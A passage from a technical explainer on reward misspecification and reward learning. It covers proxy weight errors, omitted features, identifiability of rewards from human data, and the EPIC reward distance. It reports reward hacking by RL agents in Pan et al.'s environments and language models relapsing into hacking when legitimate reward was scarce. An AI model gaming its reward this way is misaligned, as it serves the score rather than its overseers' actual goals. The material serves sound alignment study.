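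The same rule applies to the proxy. If the weights are positive, the best choice is the kitchen when its weight exceeds the sum of the other two, and the attic and bedroom otherwise. Suppose the true weights are [1, 1.5, 3] and the designer changes only the proxy's weight for the kitchen.

| Proxy weights | Proxy return, attic and bedroom | Proxy return, kitchen | Robot cleans | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
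| [1, 1, 1] | 2 | 1 | Attic and bedroom | 2.5 |
| [1, 1, 1.9] | 2 | 1.9 | Attic and bedroom | 2.5 |
| [1, 1, 2.1] | 2 | 2.1 | Kitchen | 3 |
| [1, 1, 30] | 2 | 30 | Kitchen | 3 |

Nearly doubling the kitchen's weight gains nothing, but a small further increase gains half a point. The highest available proxy return changes smoothly throughout, so this jump doesn't show up in it. Overshooting by a factor of ten does no harm.

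The size of an error is therefore a poor predictor of how much reward the robot loses. If the true weights are [1, 1.5, 2], cleaning the attic and bedroom is best. The proxy [1, 1, 1] halves the kitchen's weight, but the robot still chooses correctly. The proxy [0.8, 1.3, 2.2] has every weight within 20 percent of the truth, but the robot cleans the kitchen and loses half a point of true reward, because all three errors favour the kitchen over the attic and bedroom.

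Brown and Niekum state that using any weights in the cone loses no reward, provided the reward isn't the same in every state. This requires the weights to be strictly inside the cone. Under the proxy [1, 1, 2], the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, and a robot that breaks the tie with a coin toss loses a quarter of a point on average under the true weights [1, 1.5, 3].

The choice of units can also change the best policy. Li and colleagues warn that a feature on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. If the designer measures kitchen dirt in grams and the rest in kilograms, the kitchen's weight is in effect a thousand times larger.

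### A cone for the best policy, a ray for the ranking

In the battery example, the cone is large. If the three proxy weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, cleaning the attic and bedroom is the best policy under the proxy five times in six. So if that is also the true best policy, a designer who knows only that the weights are positive has a good chance of getting it right.

Errors in the weights change the ranking of all policies far more easily than they change the best policy, because the weights that preserve the ranking form only a single ray inside the cone, apart from differences that affect no comparison. The cone has zero volume only in special cases, such as when the true reward ties two corners and the designer wants both to stay best.

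An error in the weights can therefore leave the best policy unchanged and still make the pair hackable. With true weights of [1, 1.5, 2] and proxy weights of [1, 1, 1], cleaning the attic and bedroom is the best choice under both rewards. But if a robot switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom 60 percent of the time and otherwise doing nothing, its proxy return rises from 1 to 1.2 while its true return falls from 2 to 1.5. An agent that trains to the optimum passes through this loss and recovers from it, but one that stops earlier may not.

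*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a single score can compress a much richer goal and still perfectly preserve the ordering a particular task needs. Problems arise when the score omits or misvalues information and the optimiser can exploit the omission or error.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan et al. designed proxy rewards with three kinds of error. In misweighting, the proxy has the right features but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. In a scope error, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses this classification.

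The four environments were a traffic simulator, a model of public policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of blood glucose in people with diabetes. Pan et al. varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the precision of the actions, the noise in the observations and the length of training. The table shows whether the true return fell as capability rose, and whether it fell abruptly.

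| Environment | Error | Flaw in the proxy | True return fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
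| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Penalises movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to hacking, while four of the other five proxies did. This is consistent with most errors in the weights staying inside the cone. But nine hand-built cases can't establish a rate, and a misweighted proxy that seems harmless may still lead to hacking with a more capable agent.

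The categories also overlap. Ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and replacing commute time with speed moves all the weight from one feature to the other, if both are in the list. In a finite environment, any error in the reward is an error in the weights on visit counts, so the cone condition covers all three kinds.

Pan et al. kept the weights fixed as they made their agents more capable, so crossing a wall can't explain the sudden drops. More likely, the proxy's best policy was wrong from the start, and the weaker agents behaved well because they couldn't find it or carry it out. Because of these drops, Pan et al. proposed a benchmark for detecting policies that behave abnormally.

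### Language models and the balance of rewards

A more recent paper, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), tested whether a shortage of legitimate reward causes models to return to hacking. Two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solved problems legitimately for a period before they went back to hacking. The researchers capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each training update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower. Easier problems, which made legitimate reward more plentiful, stopped the relapse in Phi but not in Llama, which still solved fewer of them.

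Under the cap, each correct solution that counted still earned as much as before, so the cap isn't quite a change in the reward's weights. But it suggests that the relative reward for honest work and hacking matters more than whether honest work is rewarded at all. It also shows why knowing the cone isn't enough to predict behaviour. A model learns only from the rewards it collects, so a legitimate solution that it rarely finds has little influence on training, whatever its weight.

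*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models an error in the reward by writing the learned reward for an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable and s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the training data. Suppose answer A has q = 0.8 and s = 0, and answer B has q = 0.6 and s = 1. The reward is 0.8α for A and 1 − 0.4α for B, so A has the higher reward only if α is more than five sixths.

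In this model, however, the optimum doesn't jump at the threshold. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Before training, 70 percent of the model's answers are acceptable. With λ = 0.1, this falls to 68 percent if α is 0.8, just below the threshold, and to about 60 percent if α is 0.5. The threshold still determines whether training helps or hurts, but the harm is small near it. As λ shrinks towards zero, the change at the threshold approaches the jump in the battery example.

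### Features that get no weight

Giving a feature too little weight causes a different error from giving it none. Suppose people want more of every feature and the proxy gives each a positive weight. The proxy's best policy may strike the wrong balance between features, but no other policy can improve one feature without reducing another, since that policy would have a higher proxy return. If a feature has zero weight, the best policy may leave it low even when it could be improved without reducing the others. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], a robot gets no extra reward for cleaning the bedroom after the attic, so it may leave the bedroom dirty even though it has the battery to clean both.

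In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that leave features out. Their model represents the world as a list of attributes rather than as a Markov decision process. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the true utility rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

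If this process converges, the robot drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result may not be bad. With proxy weights of [1, 1, 0], the battery robot never cleans the kitchen, and that policy is the best one if the true weights are [1, 1.5, 2].

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is arbitrarily bad. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, some attribute omitted from the proxy reward must be able to fall far enough.

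An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows what the second requirement does. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the robot ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true utility if the world started at 3 of each, but raises it if the world started at 2 of each.

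If the minimum for beauty is lowered to −10, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty to gain about 0.07 of happiness, and the total falls to about −5.7. Lowering the minimum further reduces the total further.

Neth objects that the theorem therefore doesn't show that optimising a proxy will do harm, only that it would if the minimum were low enough. He also objects that its condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail in those cases too. He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy must eventually leave the world worse than it was. In the example, it holds when the world starts at 3 of each but not when it starts at 2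 of each.

A second condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that every state that is best under the true reward keeps some feature the proxy leaves out above its minimum. When this holds, the proxy's optimum can't be the true optimum. For the battery robot with the kitchen left out, this condition is the same threshold as before, since the best policy includes the kitchen exactly when the kitchen's true weight is more than 2.5.

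Neth distinguishes omitting a feature from giving it the wrong weight, and in his example omission does much more harm. If the proxy is x + 1.5y, the robot ends with 3 units of happiness and 3.58 of beauty, for a total of 6.58, which is only 0.06 below the best possible. If the proxy omits beauty, the total is 2.4 below the best.

This example also breaks the pattern of cones and jumps, because the limit on resources is a smooth curve with no corners where the optimum could stay fixed as the weights change. Any error in the ratio of two positive weights moves the optimum, but a small error moves it only slightly. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) proves a stronger result for smooth sets of feature totals. If the true reward gives any weight to a feature the learner can't see, no weights on the remaining features make the truly best behaviour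 optimal. In a finite environment, the set of feature totals has corners, so a proxy can leave out a feature and still have exactly the right best policy.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the world starts with 4 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, true utility is their sum, and the proxy is beauty. If happiness has to stay at 4, beauty can rise to 2, which raises true utility from 5 to 6. Any increase in the proxy then also increases true utility, but the robot needs information about what it must leave unchanged.

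The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the designer includes the attributes that give the most utility for the resources they use. Here that is beauty, because it is scarce and so takes few resources to raise. The robot trades happiness for beauty, and the designer stops it when the two are equal, which is also the best state. Otherwise it would continue until happiness was gone and the total had fallen to 4.25. The guarantee assumes that the robot never destroys resources for nothing and doesn't move too fast for people to react. Neth objects that the designer has to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and people use proxies because they can't do this.

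## How much of a reward function can data reveal?

Designers who can't say what every feature is worth can try reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program works from demonstrations. In the other common method, a person watches two runs of an agent and picks the better one, and the program looks for a reward function that explains the choices.

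More data reduces random error, but some reward functions differ in ways that no amount of the same kind of data can reveal. The reward function is then only partially identifiable.

### Rewards that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data this reward would produce under unlimited observation. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. Each source therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, and a learning algorithm may end up with any reward in the same group as the true one.

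A use for the reward, such as finding the best policy, also sorts rewards into groups. Write g(R) for the result of using R. The data suffice for the use if, for all pairs of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, the data must sort rewards at least as finely as the use does.

In the two-state world, "go to 1" is the best policy under both R and R′, so a demonstrator who always acts optimally behaves the same way under either. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the designer wants only the best policy, but it does if the designer wants the whole ranking, because R and R′ put "stay put" and "switch" in opposite orders.

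If some data leaves the reward function ambiguous, anything calculated from that data alone leaves it at least as ambiguous. Successor redistribution, for example, doesn't change the Q-value of any action in any state. An optimal policy can be calculated from those Q-values, so optimal behaviour can't reveal the redistribution either.

### What each source leaves open

The table covers three kinds of demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions, choosing among all of them if several tie. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The number β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. An entropy-maximising demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

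A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a finite piece of a trajectory. A lottery is a gamble between trajectories. The results assume unlimited data from one known environment and exclude rewards for moves that the agent can never make. The last two columns refer to using the reward function in that same environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to rank all policies? | Enough to find the best policy? |
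|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Almost never | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-maximising demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | None | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state | Yes | Yes |
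| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and shaping with an equal potential at every starting state | Not always | Not always |
| Preferences over lotteries | Positive scaling, shaping with an equal potential at every starting state | Yes | Yes |

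Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more than perfect ones. In the two-state world, the ranking under R depends on two penalties, 1.5 for staying in state 0 and 2.5 for leaving state 1. A perfect demonstrator always goes to state 1, which shows only that both penalties are positive. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 moves from state 0 to state 1 about 82 percent of the time and stays in state 1 about 92 percent of the time. The log odds of these choices are 1.5 and 2.5, so the learner recovers both penalties. Under R′, whose penalties are 2 and 1, the same demonstrator would make the right choice about 88 percent of the time in state 0 and 73 percent in state 1.

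An optimal demonstrator is required to take all the best actions because otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit every demonstration. Under that reward, every action is optimal.

A perfect demonstrator also reveals little about the reward in states they never visit. Suppose the process always starts in state 1 and the true reward is R. The demonstrator stays there forever, for a return of 4, so the learner never sees what they would do in state 0. The reward for staying in state 0 could then be anything below 4, since a higher one would make it worth leaving state 1. Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators don't cause this problem, because they eventually try every action and so visit every reachable state.

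### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones

If a person never makes a mistake, their comparisons reveal only which of two trajectories is better. The usual model of a person who does make mistakes has the same form as Boltzmann rationality. With G for the total discounted reward of a trajectory, the probability of choosing the second over the first is

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

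Mistakes are more common when the two are close, so how often a person makes them shows how large the gap is.

Suppose trajectories A, B and C have the same returns as the three options in the earlier example, which are 3, 2 and 0 under the true reward and 3, 0.5 and 0 under the proxy. Noiseless comparisons of the trajectories can't distinguish these rewards because both rank A above B and B above C, although they disagree about whether some gambles between A and C are better than B. A noisy judge with β = 1 prefers B to C 88 percent of the time under the true reward and 62 percent under the proxy, so enough of its comparisons would distinguish the two.

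Preferences over lotteries reveal the same thing without any noise. If someone finds B as good as a gamble between A and C, the odds of that gamble show where B's value lies between those of A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such preferences determine a utility function up to a positive scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the utility is a return, the scale and constant correspond to positive scaling and shaping of the reward function.

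Noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward function exactly because the model allows a single move to be compared with no move at all. If a judge with β = 1 prefers a move to nothing 73 percent of the time, the move's reward must be 1. Few people could make that comparison sensibly. Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal only differences in return, so adding a constant to every return doesn't affect them.

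Noiseless comparisons of segments reveal more about the reward function in some environments than in others. Skalse and colleagues give two extreme cases. In the first case, one state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, and this tie determines the exact ratio of the rewards. In the second case, the agent gets a positive reward for its first move and no reward after that. Any other positive reward for that move would give the same comparisons.

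The advantage of noise depends on its exact form. Suppose a judge picks the worse trajectory one time in ten, however large the gap. The mistakes then carry no information about the size of the gap. A learner that assumes the formula above, and sees only comparisons of A with B and B with C, will infer that B's value is halfway between A's and C's. It will then prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A, and C otherwise, over getting B for certain, although the gamble is worth 1.8 and B is worth 2. Comparisons of A with C would expose the error, because the formula predicts that the judge picks A about 99 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 90 percent.

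How well human judgements identify a reward function depends on what people judge as well as how often they make mistakes. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which cites work by Knox and colleagues, a model in which people judge by regret identifies rewards better than one in which they add up the rewards in each segment. Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

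### When combining sources helps

If one data source can distinguish all the rewards that another can, adding the second source gains nothing. For example, perfect demonstrations add nothing to unlimited Boltzmann-rational ones. But in some pairs, each source can distinguish rewards that the other can't, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining such a pair always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

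Q-functions and the returns of whole trajectories are such a pair. Redistribution changes returns but not Q-functions. Shaping changes Q-functions, but it leaves returns unchanged if the potential is zero at every starting state. No nonzero change to the reward is both a shaping and a redistribution, so the two sources together determine the reward for every move the agent can make.

In a single environment, most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward function, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 1. If the same action leads to X 80 percent of the time in a second environment and has an average reward of 1.6 there, the only rewards that fit both averages are 2 for X and 0 for Y.

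With three possible next states, the learner needs three environments, and no environment's transition probabilities may be a weighted combination of the others'. A survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a 2022 proof of a similar condition. If the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if the data don't fully identify it.

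### Using a learned reward in a different environment

People often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for instance in a simulator and then on a real robot. Redistribution that is harmless in the first environment can give an action any expected reward in the second if the action's transition probabilities differ there. The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that one redistribution can do this for every such action at once, with a separately chosen expected reward for each.

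Finding such a reward means solving two equations for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability in the simulator, and with probabilities of 51 and 49 percent in reality. The true reward is 1 in either case, and the target is −100. The rewards x and y must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = −100

The solution is x = −5,049 and y = 5,051. This reward fits the demonstrations in the simulator perfectly, but in the real world an agent that maximises it will take extreme measures to avoid the action.

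The theorem applies to any data that can be calculated from a Q-function, which includes all three kinds of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate show that it is enough for the new environment to differ in a single state. The spurious reward for one action can be so large that it outweighs everything else, so the rewards that fit the data include two that rank policies in the new environment in almost opposite orders.

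The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons and lotteries, because redistribution changes the returns of individual trajectories. The only ambiguity they can leave is shaping and scaling, which preserve the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities. But they reveal nothing about the rewards for moves that were impossible in the first environment and are possible in the second.

The theorem identifies reward functions that could fit the data but doesn't predict which one a learner would choose. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would correctly choose 1 and 1 in the example. A cap on the size of the rewards also limits the damage. If x and y must lie between −10 and 10, the action's expected reward in reality must lie between 0.82 and 1.18. The smaller the change in the environment, the larger the rewards needed to do harm.

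The theorem also needs rewards that depend on the next state. Without that dependence, there is nothing to redistribute, and the Q-function determines the reward completely. Skalse and colleagues point out that one can always put rewards in this simpler form by adding states that record what has just happened, but the learner may have no data about those states. Using the simpler form without them amounts to assuming that people don't care how an action turns out, which is false of someone crossing an icy bridge.

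*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even with these simpler rewards, expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential for each state. The shaping term now uses the average potential of the possible next states, which depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the potential is 1,000 at X and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward for an action that reaches X half the time is then 450 too high, which offsets the later loss in X. If the probability of reaching X changes to 51 percent, the expected loss rises to 459 while the learned reward stays the same, so the action looks 9 points worse than it is.

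A change in the discount rate causes the same problem, as the detour example showed. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations aren't guaranteed to reveal even the best policy at a new discount rate, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next.

### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. Real people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the learner's model of the demonstrator can be before the learner infers the wrong reward.

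A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no error at all. It takes every action it sees to be optimal, including the slips.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the ranking of policies right only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, though possibly with a different β. If β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers penalties of 3 and 5 in the two-state world instead of 1.5 and 2.5, which doubles the reward but leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the demonstrator is more careful in state 0, with a β of 2 there and 1 in state 1, the learner infers penalties of 3 and 2.5 and wrongly ranks "switch" above "stay put".

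Skalse and Abate prove that the learner still finds the best policy whenever, in each state, the demonstrator takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. Occasional random mistakes therefore don't prevent this, but a habit of choosing worse actions can. If the demonstrator maximises entropy, the learner still ranks policies correctly when its only error is about how much weight the demonstrator gives to unpredictability.

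Errors about the demonstrator's beliefs are more serious. Suppose the learner thinks an action leads to X half the time, but the demonstrator acts on a probability of 51 percent. By the transfer theorem, the demonstrator would behave identically under two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders in the environment the learner assumes. The learner infers a single reward from this behaviour, so its projected angle to at least one of the two must be roughly 90 degrees or more. This holds however small the error in the probability is.

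The same holds for the discount rate. The standard models all assume that people discount by a constant factor per step, which is known to be wrong. Experiments suggest that people discount steeply at first and more gently later. For example, someone may prefer 10 dollars today to 11 tomorrow but also prefer 11 dollars in 31 days to 10 in 30, and no single discount rate produces both choices.

Even with the right model, a small error in the observed behaviour can mislead the learner. A demonstrator with weak preferences, represented by penalties of 0.015 and 0.025, makes the better choice 50.4 percent of the time in state 0 and 50.6 percent in state 1. If the observed frequencies are off by little more than one percentage point, the learner may infer the opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

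They concede that such rewards are unlikely, and consider requiring rewards to have a minimum size. This doesn't help, because adding large shaping terms to a tiny preference makes the reward large without changing behaviour. The minimum would have to apply to the part of the reward that affects the ranking, which means assuming that the demonstrator isn't close to indifferent.

These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors.

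### Inferring preferences and irrationality together

If the assumed model is the problem, the learner could try to infer the model from the data too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this fails. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy.

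If we don't know how a person plans, any reward function fits their behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Someone who takes an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and plan well, or may want to get wet and always choose the worst action for that goal. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it gives the same behaviour in every environment, so watching the person elsewhere doesn't help distinguish these explanations. If the planner is known, data from several environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward.

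An agent that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee low regret by choosing cautiously. Suppose the reward might be either R or −R. Under R, a policy's regret is the highest possible return minus its own return. Under −R, its regret is its own return minus the lowest possible return, with both returns still measured by R. These two regrets add up to the full range of returns, so at least one of them is half the range or more. In the two-state world, returns under R have a range of 3.5, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1.75.

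Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this favours absurd answers. Three are almost as simple as the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing, and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
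- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of someone's wishes and biases needs more information, because it must specify which of their actions were mistakes. Its reversed version is about as simple as the original. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that it holds for reasonable languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

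The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that when two theories make identical predictions, it usually makes no difference which one people use. The choice does matter for rewards, because agents also act on them. An agent that maximises R and one that maximises −R do opposite things, even though both rewards predict the person's behaviour equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no observation can supply them. They think people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

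One candidate is Skalse and Abate's condition that people take the best action more often than any other. It rules out the reversed account and is enough to find the best policy. But under this condition, the best policy is to take the person's most common action in each state, which an agent could copy without learning a reward. Learning the reward is worthwhile if it carries over to new situations or corrects people's habitual mistakes. Demonstrations can't guarantee that it carries over, and the condition assumes that people's most common action is never a mistake.

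### Choosing well when many rewards fit

Most reward-learning algorithms pick some reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose using all the rewards that fit. For each possible decision, the learner finds the largest loss that any of these rewards would assign to it, then makes the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. They call the worst-case loss that remains the uninformativeness of the data for that use of the reward.

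This gives a bound on the error rather than a yes-or-no answer. In the example with a 51 percent chance of X, the framework of Skalse and colleagues classes the data as insufficient. But with rewards between −10 and 10, the robust estimate of the action's expected reward is 1, with an error of at most 0.18, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

Lazzati and Metelli's test case is a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, but the learner isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much more Alice would value always steering right than always steering left over five steps, using six pieces of feedback that include demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories and between policies. The true difference is 0.39.

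Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards. A comparison, for example, requires one return to be at least as high as another. The learner's algorithm, Rob-ReL, searches the remaining rewards for the smallest and largest possible differences, which are −0.62 and 1.02. It reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. If the learner had picked an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, the error could have been as large as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers, and reporting a single fitted reward would not have shown this.

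Rob-ReL only estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only moderately with the size of the problem. Other tasks, such as finding a good policy for a new environment, need other algorithms.

The guarantee also requires that the true reward be among those that fit the data. The method can allow for a demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by a known amount, but if Alice gives a wrong answer in a comparison, the learner may rule out her true reward, and the worst-case error then guarantees nothing about that reward. Dropping every assumption about how her answers relate to her wishes would avoid this, but then every reward fits, and the robust choice does no better than the half-range guarantee.

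## How can two reward functions be compared without training an agent?

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's behaviour under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It is slow, and a bad score may result from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good score can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the error until the agent works somewhere A is out of reach and goes to C instead of B.

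Comparing the two rewards directly avoids these problems but requires a true reward to compare with. This mostly limits the method to benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward or have a careful approximation of it.

### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

The straight-line distance between two rewards, each treated as a list of numbers, is misleading because of scale alone, as Skalse and colleagues pointed out. In the two-state world, R and 10R rank all policies identically but are about 20 apart, while 0.01R and −0.01R rank them in opposite orders but are only about 0.04 apart.

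Potential shaping causes the same problem. In the earlier example with states A and B and a discount rate of 0.9, the original reward gives 1 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise. The shaped version ranks all policies the same way, yet its distance from the original is 13.5. A reward that gives 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise is only 1.4 from the original, but its best policy is to stay in B, while the original's is to alternate between the states.

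### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by rewriting each reward in a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The lower-case letters denote the move whose reward we are rewriting. The capital letters denote random states and actions drawn from distributions the user chooses, with S and S′ drawn independently from the same distribution. The three averages are therefore the mean rewards for leaving s′, for leaving s, and for a random move.

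To see why shaping drops out, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and write m for the average potential.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ E[R(s′,A,S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s,A,S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γ E[R(S,A,S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The additions sum to zero. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels the potential of the next state, and the average reward for leaving s cancels the potential of the current one. The last term cancels the multiples of m that these two averages leave.

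With A and B equally likely, the original reward averages 0.5 for transitions from A, 0 for those from B and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is therefore 1 + 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.275. The corresponding averages for the shaped reward are 5, −5.5 and −0.25, which give the same canonical reward, 10 − 4.95 − 5 + 0.225 = 0.275.

| Move | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both | Reward for staying in B | Its canonical form |
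|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | −0.225 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.225 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.725 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | −0.225 | 1 | 0.725 |

The two canonical rewards can still differ in scale. EPIC removes this difference by taking their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converting it to the Pearson distance, √((1−ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

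If the four moves are equally likely, both canonical columns average zero, so their correlation is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares, −0.2025/√(0.2525 · 1.1525) = −0.375. The distance from the original reward to the reward for staying in B is √(1.375/2), or 0.83. The distance from the original reward to its shaped version is 0.

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC can also be written as half the straight-line distance between the two canonical rewards after scaling each to length 1. So straight-line distance works better once the effects of shaping and scale are removed. They add that Gleave and colleagues let the user choose one distribution for the averages and another for the correlation, which invalidates some of the theory.

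If a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, its canonical form is the reward minus its average, and EPIC reduces to a correlation between two lists of rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this kind of shortcut to score a system that predicts rewards.

EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it doesn't remove successor redistribution. This is deliberate, because rewards that differ by redistribution can stop being equivalent when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy, and the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under one of them takes a route with less reward to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, which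 is coincidentally also the distance between R and R′ in the two-state world.

### What the distance says about lost return

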